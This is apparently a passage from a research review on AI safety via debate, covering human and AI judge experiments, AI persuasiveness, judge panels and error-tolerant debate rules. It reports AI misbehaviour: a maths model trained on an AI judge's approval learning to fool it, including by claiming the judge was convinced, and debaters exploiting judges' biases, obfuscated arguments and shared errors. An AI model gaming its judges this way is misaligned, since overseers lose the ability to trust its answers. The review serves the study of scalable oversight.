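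The researchers also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the human results cover a single subject.

### When judges know what the system thinks

In these consultancies, the adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer and was wrong about half the time. A real AI system may be right far more often, and the person checking it may know that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, in this case that the system is probably right.

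Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who conversed with a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that participants did well by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right.

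Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since harder questions could lead to both more conversation and more mistakes. But people could have beaten the model without judging its arguments, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works as long as people can answer some questions the model gets wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

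Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people, using questions that were hard for non-specialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking with it, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but it gave no advantage overall. When a model is right three times out of four, a two-point drop in people's accuracy on the questions it gets right would cancel a six-point gain on those it gets wrong.

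In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and some also received its guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. It is reasonable to trust a system that is usually right, but research should on average make people less sure of a wrong answer. Participants may have looked for evidence that supported the answers and stopped when they found some.

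Neither study tested debate, because no opponent replied to the model. But they show how much the case for debate depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and Rahman's judges had sided with it at the same rates as before, they would have scored about 79%, more than they scored after debates. They would have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

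Experimenters still have a good reason to make the consultant wrong half the time. Oversight is meant to catch a system whose answers people can't take on trust, and a system with high average accuracy may still be wrong on the questions that matter most. A debate can also reduce judges' deference to the system if the organisers don't reveal which answer it gives when it isn't assigned a side.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

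Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden passage. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and images of black holes. They did not have specialists check the statements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. They wrote their turns in each round at the same time, and the researchers prepared versions in both orders so that neither statement benefited from coming first.

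One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it gave up on exploratory research. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other debater insisted that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge can settle this only by remembering Concorde, because both debaters sound confident and the judge can't check their claims.

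Participants first said whether they accepted a true or a false general belief about the topic, such as whether anybody had built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Each person judged one topic, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. One group answered a question about a related point after the debate, and two groups went on to a discussion. The table gives their accuracy before that discussion:

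| | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, followed by discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, followed by discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The sizes of the two discussion groups follow from the reported percentages. The five groups add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the stated total of 507.

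Carro and colleagues base their main conclusion on the first row, where accuracy rose by 16 points to 57.6%. The gain had a p-value of 0.028 after correction for the number of tests. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. The debates helped this group, but the result doesn't establish that judges ended up doing better than chance.

The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. Judges began at 41.3%, partly because the researchers balanced the group between people with true and false general beliefs and wrote plausible false statements. Luck probably played a part too, since judges in this group with a false general belief chose the right statement only 20% of the time before the debate, compared with 30% to 38% for similar judges in the other groups.

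When more people start out wrong than right, random switching raises accuracy. In this group, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answers. If those who began right and those who began wrong had been equally likely to switch, accuracy would have risen by about four points. But 19 of the 54 who began wrong switched, compared with four of the 38 who began right. That gap is too large for random switching to explain, so the debates moved people towards the truth, though probably by less than the full 16-point rise in accuracy.

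Combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate gives a more precise estimate. Accuracy among these 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (95% interval about 53% to 64%). The final score is reliably above chance but far below the 84% and 88% that judges reached with hidden passages.

Carro and colleagues say that debate improves accuracy whereas consultancy does not. For human judges, they compared accuracy after each procedure with its starting level, but they do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy. From their figures, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy (95% interval about −6 to +24). The gain in accuracy was 18.8 points larger with debate (interval about +2 to +36), but the debate group started lower, which favors debate in this comparison. Debate may well be better than consultancy here, and Rahman's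 larger experiment also supports that, but these two groups are too small to show it convincingly.

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not improve their accuracy. In the debate group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Debate also left a large gap between judges who began with a true general belief and those who began with a false one. In the main debate group, the former finished at 70.2% accuracy and the latter at 44.4%, despite improving by 24 points. This resembles the earlier experiments in which contrary evidence shifted people's beliefs, but not far enough. An AI debater that knew which misconceptions a judge held could use them to defend false answers.

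The AI judges in the same study had mixed results, with debate raising accuracy for some models and lowering it for others.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. They studied voting by regrouping existing answers rather than running a new experiment, putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

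The 19-point gain overstates the benefit of voting. A majority vote exaggerates whichever way its members lean, so it lowers a starting score that is below 50% and raises a final score that is above 50%. The final 62.5% is only about four points higher than the 58.6% for individual judges. These groups also reuse answers from the experiments above, so they don't provide independent evidence that debate works.

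Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI judges, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

In the selection task, by contrast, discussion helped because one person could demonstrate the answer to the others. A person who correctly believes that the United States banned supersonic flights cannot demonstrate it in the same way. The judges had also already read both sides, so they may have had few new arguments to offer each other.

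Judges' confidence helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. Among people who judged alone or before discussion, about 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so organisers who relied on it would need another way to settle most questions.

### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

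The debaters in these experiments argued however they chose, but in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) altered one side's style to see whether it would sway the judge. They used four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the full story and were not allowed to invent facts, and the judge knew only what they revealed.

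The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding needless jargon, including fallacies, or exploiting people's tendency to cling to the first information they receive. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

Altering one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the experiment was too small to establish that any one of them worked. Of the participants who correctly identified the altered side, 48% chose it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the technique may have protected them, or people who already disbelieved a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

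The figure of 8.6 points may not apply to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. This makes the debates less typical, but training would apply a similar and much stronger selection. The researchers also rewrote the opponent's speeches without changing the honest side's, whereas in a live debate the honest side could adapt.

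Speaking order seemed to have a larger effect than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues fixed the order within each story, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done worse on the second pair because those stories were harder. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to run every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates.

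Averaging the two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 52%. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so the judges might have done worse unaided. The innocent suspect in each debate was the one earlier readers of the story had been most inclined to blame.

### What separates high accuracy from low

The experiments with debates produced these results:

| | Questions | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
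|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Long passages | No clear gain | Judges without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Long passages, hidden from the judge | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Long passages, hidden from the judge | 88% | 60% without a debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 70% | 63% before the debate, 60% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 59% (three groups combined) | 48% before the debate, 49% after consultancy |
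| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories, hidden from the judge | About 52% | None |

Hiding information from the judge can't by itself explain the high scores, because Liu's judges had not read the stories either. How debaters can use the hidden text seems to matter more. Particular sentences usually support the answer to a question about a passage, and a debater can quote them to the judge. In a detective story, the same facts can fit two suspects, and the solution depends on how the reader combines them. Liu's debaters were also not allowed to introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so an honest debater couldn't answer a misleading interpretation with a new quotation.

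The other experiments fit this pattern. Rahman's debaters cited sources, but the judges couldn't look at those sources. Carro's debaters had no shared source to quote, and the judges were even less accurate.

Judges' prior beliefs probably matter as well. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. In Rahman's experiment, debates corrected 62% of the wrong answers that people had given with low confidence but only 33% of those given with high confidence. For people with no opinion about a story they haven't read, the figure should be closer to 62%.

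The experiments also differed in how much practice the judges had. Michael's judges took part repeatedly and Rahman's judged about nine debates each, whereas Carro's and Liu's judged only one each. Practice could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could use questions about hidden passages, some with answers stated in the text and others with answers that must be inferred. They could randomly assign judges to see either verified quotations or only the debaters' paraphrases, and to have either practice on earlier debates with feedback or no practice. If quotations account for most of the success, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy on questions whose answers are stated in the text, even among practised judges.

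## Evidence on speakers trained to persuade

No AI debater in those experiments had trained against human judges. Most psychological evidence has a similar limitation. A researcher writes arguments, alibis or trial summaries, usually aiming for typical examples, and reports how well people judge them on average. A debater trained to win will instead favour whatever the judge gets wrong.

### How searching for errors changes a judge's accuracy

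Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary questions but makes the same mistake on the other 5%, perhaps because they all depend on noticing a confounded study. If a dishonest debater chose its arguments without regard to the judge, the judge would get about one decisive question in twenty wrong. But if training steers debates so that 80% of the decisive questions are the kind the judge gets wrong, the judge gets only 20% of them right. The judge's ability hasn't changed, and the judge would still score 95% on a test of ordinary questions.

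The debater doesn't need to know in advance where the mistakes lie. Suppose each argument it could make for a false answer has a 5% chance of depending on something the judge gets wrong. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n arguments will work is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Arguments tried | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

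Arguments for the same falsehood tend to resemble each other, so the real probability would rise more slowly. But a training run can try thousands of arguments and repeat the ones that win.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they would do against a trained debater. Psychology is more useful for identifying the kinds of questions that judges tend to get wrong. For example, students in Evans's study accepted invalid arguments far more often when the conclusions were believable, an effect called belief bias. A dishonest debater rewarded for winning would learn to make invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even if nobody had told it about this effect.

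### How persuasive AI systems have become

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Because there is no correct amount to give, the donations show that the appeals worked but not that anybody was misled.

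The advantage may depend on the setting. *This House Debates AI* (2026) entered a language model in formal debates against human experts, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about equal to them for convincingness, evidence and originality. They also tended to shift their views towards the side they thought had won, whether the speaker was human or AI. Much of the model's advantage was therefore in surface features that can sway readers without making an argument stronger.

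An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), looked at what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people took part, most of them talking with one of 19 models about political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the individual did. A 51% increase would turn an 8-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale into a shift of about 12 points.

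Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to increase the share of false claims. The more persuasive models seem to have succeeded by filling their replies with information, some of it wrong. Rewarding a debater for persuasion could therefore lead it to make more false claims, even if no one asks it to lie.

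Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) measured mistakes more directly than studies of political opinion do, since a changed opinion is not necessarily a mistake. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, people took a quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, who pushed them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. Quiz takers followed the model more often than the human persuaders. The model raised their scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

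As in the conversations about conspiracy theories, only one side spoke. The usefulness of debate depends on whether the truth still gives an advantage when both speakers are this persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with four language models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked the models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, kept the 145 on which each model's view was stable, and had the models debate them in front of an AI judge.

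The models won more often when they defended their own views. This fits the idea that honesty is easier to defend, although the questions had no correct answers and nobody had trained the models to win debates. But a separate AI model that compared arguments side by side rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model tended to choose the judge's side over its own.

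### Training against a judge, with and without an opponent

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training an AI model on human approval can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers. Researchers have since seen AI judges fooled in much the same way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an AI system, Alice, trained to solve competition mathematics problems. Alice's reward depended on whether an AI judge decided that its solutions were correct. As training continued, the judge approved more and more of the solutions, but their actual accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Alice learned to fool the judge in every version the researchers tried. Its tactics included announcing that the judge was convinced.

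The researchers then added an opponent, Bob, who was rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. With Bob present, Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice's best accuracy with the judge alone and her best accuracy when training used the correct answers. For example, if those two figures were 60% and 80%, debate would have reached 69%.

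Bob also tried to fool the judge, writing in bold and capitals and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs with no length limit on his visible statements, accuracy collapsed. The researchers think Bob had the advantage because he saw Alice's solution before choosing his attack, while she had to write something that would survive any attack. They also worry that a length limit could keep him from explaining a subtle mistake.

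In this kind of training, Bob doesn't have to be honest. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate, so a misleading attack does little harm if Alice responds by writing sounder solutions. It does more harm if true and false solutions lose equally often, because Alice then has no reason to prefer the true ones.

A further reply from Alice helped more when the judge was weaker. Accuracy with a weakened judge who saw her reply was almost the same as with a standard judge who didn't. If the same is true of people, laypeople judging a difficult subject may need longer debates than experts do.

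Other experiments also suggest that persuasive skill can help judges when speakers compete. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters against each other made AI judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues got a similar result with human judges by choosing more persuasive arguments for both sides, although they did not train the debaters against those judges. Together with the mathematics experiment, these results suggest that training a single speaker to please a judge is much more dangerous than training two opponents.

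### When an honest opponent can correct the judge

In the example of the judge who is wrong on 5% of questions, the honest debater can point out the judge's mistakes. Suppose this corrects three-quarters of them. Each dishonest argument then has a 1.25% chance of success instead of 5%, and the chance that at least one of 50 will work drops from 92% to 47%.

Training would then push the dishonest debater towards exploiting mistakes that the judge won't give up. Some mistakes are easy to correct. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, many people accepted the right answer after reading one short argument. Other mistakes are harder to correct, even with cross-examination, which helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group but not that a study measured the wrong thing. To predict how well a judge will do against trained debaters, researchers need to know which mistakes persist after a good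 objection.

In experiments at OpenAI with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or "obfuscated arguments", whose flaws are very hard to find (Barnes and Christiano, 2020, cited by the UK government's AI Security Institute). For example, a dishonest debater might support a false claim with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If the opponent can't show the judge the mistake, the judge may side with the dishonest debater.

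Barnes and Christiano proposed dealing with ambiguity through a form of cross-examination in which one debater can question a copy of the other saved earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust the meaning of an ambiguous statement to fit. This works with AI systems but is hard to test with people, because researchers can't save a copy of a human debater. In its agenda, UK AISI also calls for human trials of a newer method, prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions.

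### Assuming that people are wrong on few questions

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI suggested in 2025 that the rules of debate could be made to tolerate systematic human error. In theory, a debate replaces a much longer procedure that would ask a person a huge number of small questions. Asking more questions averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so the procedure has to avoid the systematic errors by reaching its answer through other questions.

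This is possible only if there aren't too many errors. Irving therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. In his debate, Alice tries to show that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he likes.

If people are wrong on no more than that fraction, Bob can use his replacements to correct all their mistakes, so Alice can't win by relying on any of those mistakes. She can win only with an argument that would hold up whichever answers Bob replaced.

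Suppose there are 1,000 relevant questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. Alice claims that a bridge is safe. If her whole argument depends on one inspector's opinion of one weld, Bob replaces that opinion and wins. If she has 21 separate checks that all support her and needs only a majority of them, she still has 11 after Bob replaces ten. The rule protects the judge, but it also means Alice will lose with a true statement if it has only one line of support.

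The assumption also depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would ask them. A low error rate on normal questions would not make debate safe, as with the judge who is right on 95% of ordinary questions.

A commenter on Irving's post raised a problem with the new rule. The questions that matter to one debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob's limit applies to the full set, he could replace every answer that helps Alice, and she would lose even when she was right.

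Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how often people make errors on the questions that debaters actually ask. They can record those questions, but they may not know what the normal questions are. They would still have to assume that people get most of the recorded questions right, and they would need to keep checking because further training could change what debaters ask.

Existing experiments on judges can't supply a value for ε, the allowance for error, because researchers chose the questions. Another commenter asked how to measure ε when the right answers are unknown. People replying to the post suggested asking larger teams of experts, with more time, to answer a sample of the questions and treating their answers as more accurate. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This would find the largest workable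 allowance, which may be smaller than the number of errors people make.

There is also the practical difficulty that Bob can't list in advance every answer he would replace. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question separately, while testing it on a sample to make sure it doesn't replace too many answers. He acknowledges that the copy might have to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

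### Why more judges may not help

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member's vote. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

For seven judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right when at least four of them are. The probability is:

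C(7,4)p⁴(1 − p)³ + C(7,5)p⁵(1 − p)² + C(7,6)p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

Here C(7,4) is the number of ways to choose four judges from seven. If p is 60% on every question, the formula gives 71%. Now suppose that the judges still average 60%, but are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half:

| | One judge | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% accuracy on every question | 60% | 71% |
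| Easy half | 90% | 99.7% |
| Hard half | 30% | 13% |
| Easy and hard halves together | 60% | 56% |

The panel does worse than a single judge, even though the judges don't copy each other, because voting makes the panel right more often on the easy half but wrong more often on the hard half. Adding more judges would bring overall accuracy down towards 50%. A debater who could steer every debate to the hard half would beat the panel 87% of the time and a single judge 70% of the time.

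Researchers can use a correlation to measure how far judges share their errors. It is 0 if every question is equally hard for the judges, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the example, it is 0.375, which is the variance in accuracy between questions (0.09) divided by the largest variance possible with an average accuracy of 60% (0.24).

Panels of AI judges can have much higher correlations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for panels built from one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. Calculations that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were typically off by less than one. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

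*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges shared errors even in cases where one judge was confident. Other AI judges also graded 83 cases in which a grading model called Jev had confidently disagreed with the reference label. The median verdict of a panel of three language models matched Jev's in 82 of them. Some of these verdicts may not be errors, because some reference labels may be mistaken. None of the panels reliably beat the best single judge.

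People may share fewer errors than copies of a model do, but the psychological evidence is a reason not to rely on this. Mock jurors and trial judges both failed to notice that a study was confounded, despite their very different training. Carro and colleagues found only a small benefit from having human judges vote after a debate, and most of those judges were reading about subjects they didn't know well.

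### Choosing judges who make different mistakes

A panel can work well if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each always wrong on 10% of questions. If these are the same questions for all three, a debater who finds them can beat the panel every time. If no two judges are wrong on the same question, the majority is always right.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy, but warn that a majority vote will preserve an error that most of the jurors share. Carro and colleagues cite the paper in their study of human and AI judges.

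Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, telling some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven different judges. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, although that drop could be due to chance.

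During discussion, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one only if the panel was diverse. In seven-judge panels of identical models, they gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In diverse panels, the rates were 11% and 28%. The diverse judges had different demographic profiles as well as different underlying models, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

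These debates also used fixed pairs of statements. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore describe average performance, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata want panels to withstand any false claim that a debater could steer towards. A panel might do well on 100 statements chosen by researchers even if its members share a weakness that a debater would find through training.

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgment, limited expertise, conflicting values, limited attention and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. More judges could ease the shortage of attention, but they would not supply expertise they all lack.

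One question in UK AISI's agenda for cognitive science is whether people's judgments become more reliable when researchers pool their verdicts, let them discuss a question first or give them more time to think. Extra time may be wasted on questions that are very easy or too hard to resolve, so researchers also want to know whether people can tell which questions deserve it. Another open problem is whether a small change to a debate, such as different wording, can produce a very different verdict, which would let a trained debater search for wording that wins.

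Another question in the agenda is whether developers should give more weight to confident judges, or less to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Among Carro's human judges, weighting votes by confidence did slightly better than a simple majority. But Koriat's 2012 study found that on questions most people get wrong, more confident people tend to be wrong more often. A dishonest debater would try to steer the debate toward such questions, so a weighting scheme that works on ordinary questions could make the panel easier to fool.
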